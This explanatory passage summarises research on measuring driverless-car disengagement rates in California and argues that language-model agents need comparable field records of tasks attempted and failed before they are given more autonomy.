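Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with driverless test cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and Pony AI's had 43. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.225 for Pony AI. Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish Waymo's apparent fall of about 2% a month from no change once they allowed for overdispersion, meaning that its monthly counts varied more than chance would explain. They recommend that a company in this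 position keep monitoring and not report progress yet. The rates for Pony AI and a third company, Cruise, fell by about 14% and 7% a month, and these improvements remained clear after the same correction.

The statistical method is old, and it worked because the companies had to report both their disengagements and their mileage. But a disengagement isn't a crash, and the count misses dangerous moments in which nobody took over. Pan and colleagues found no comparable field records for agents based on language models. Such records would have to include how many tasks an agent attempted, which version and tools it used, and how many tasks went wrong. Reports of single incidents can't replace these records because they omit how many tasks went well.

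Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical formula fits agents, but they don't want to abandon it. They point out that software engineers counted defects before they had formal models of reliability, and think agent researchers should likewise measure behaviour now while they work out what counts as a failure and under which conditions a guarantee should hold. Pan and colleagues would have operators define both in writing before giving a system more autonomy, and start with tasks that a person confirms. In both approaches, the required reliability depends on what the system may do alone. By Rabanser and colleagues' standard, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest might be useful for drafting refunds that a clerk checks, but an airline shouldn't let it pay refunds on its own.
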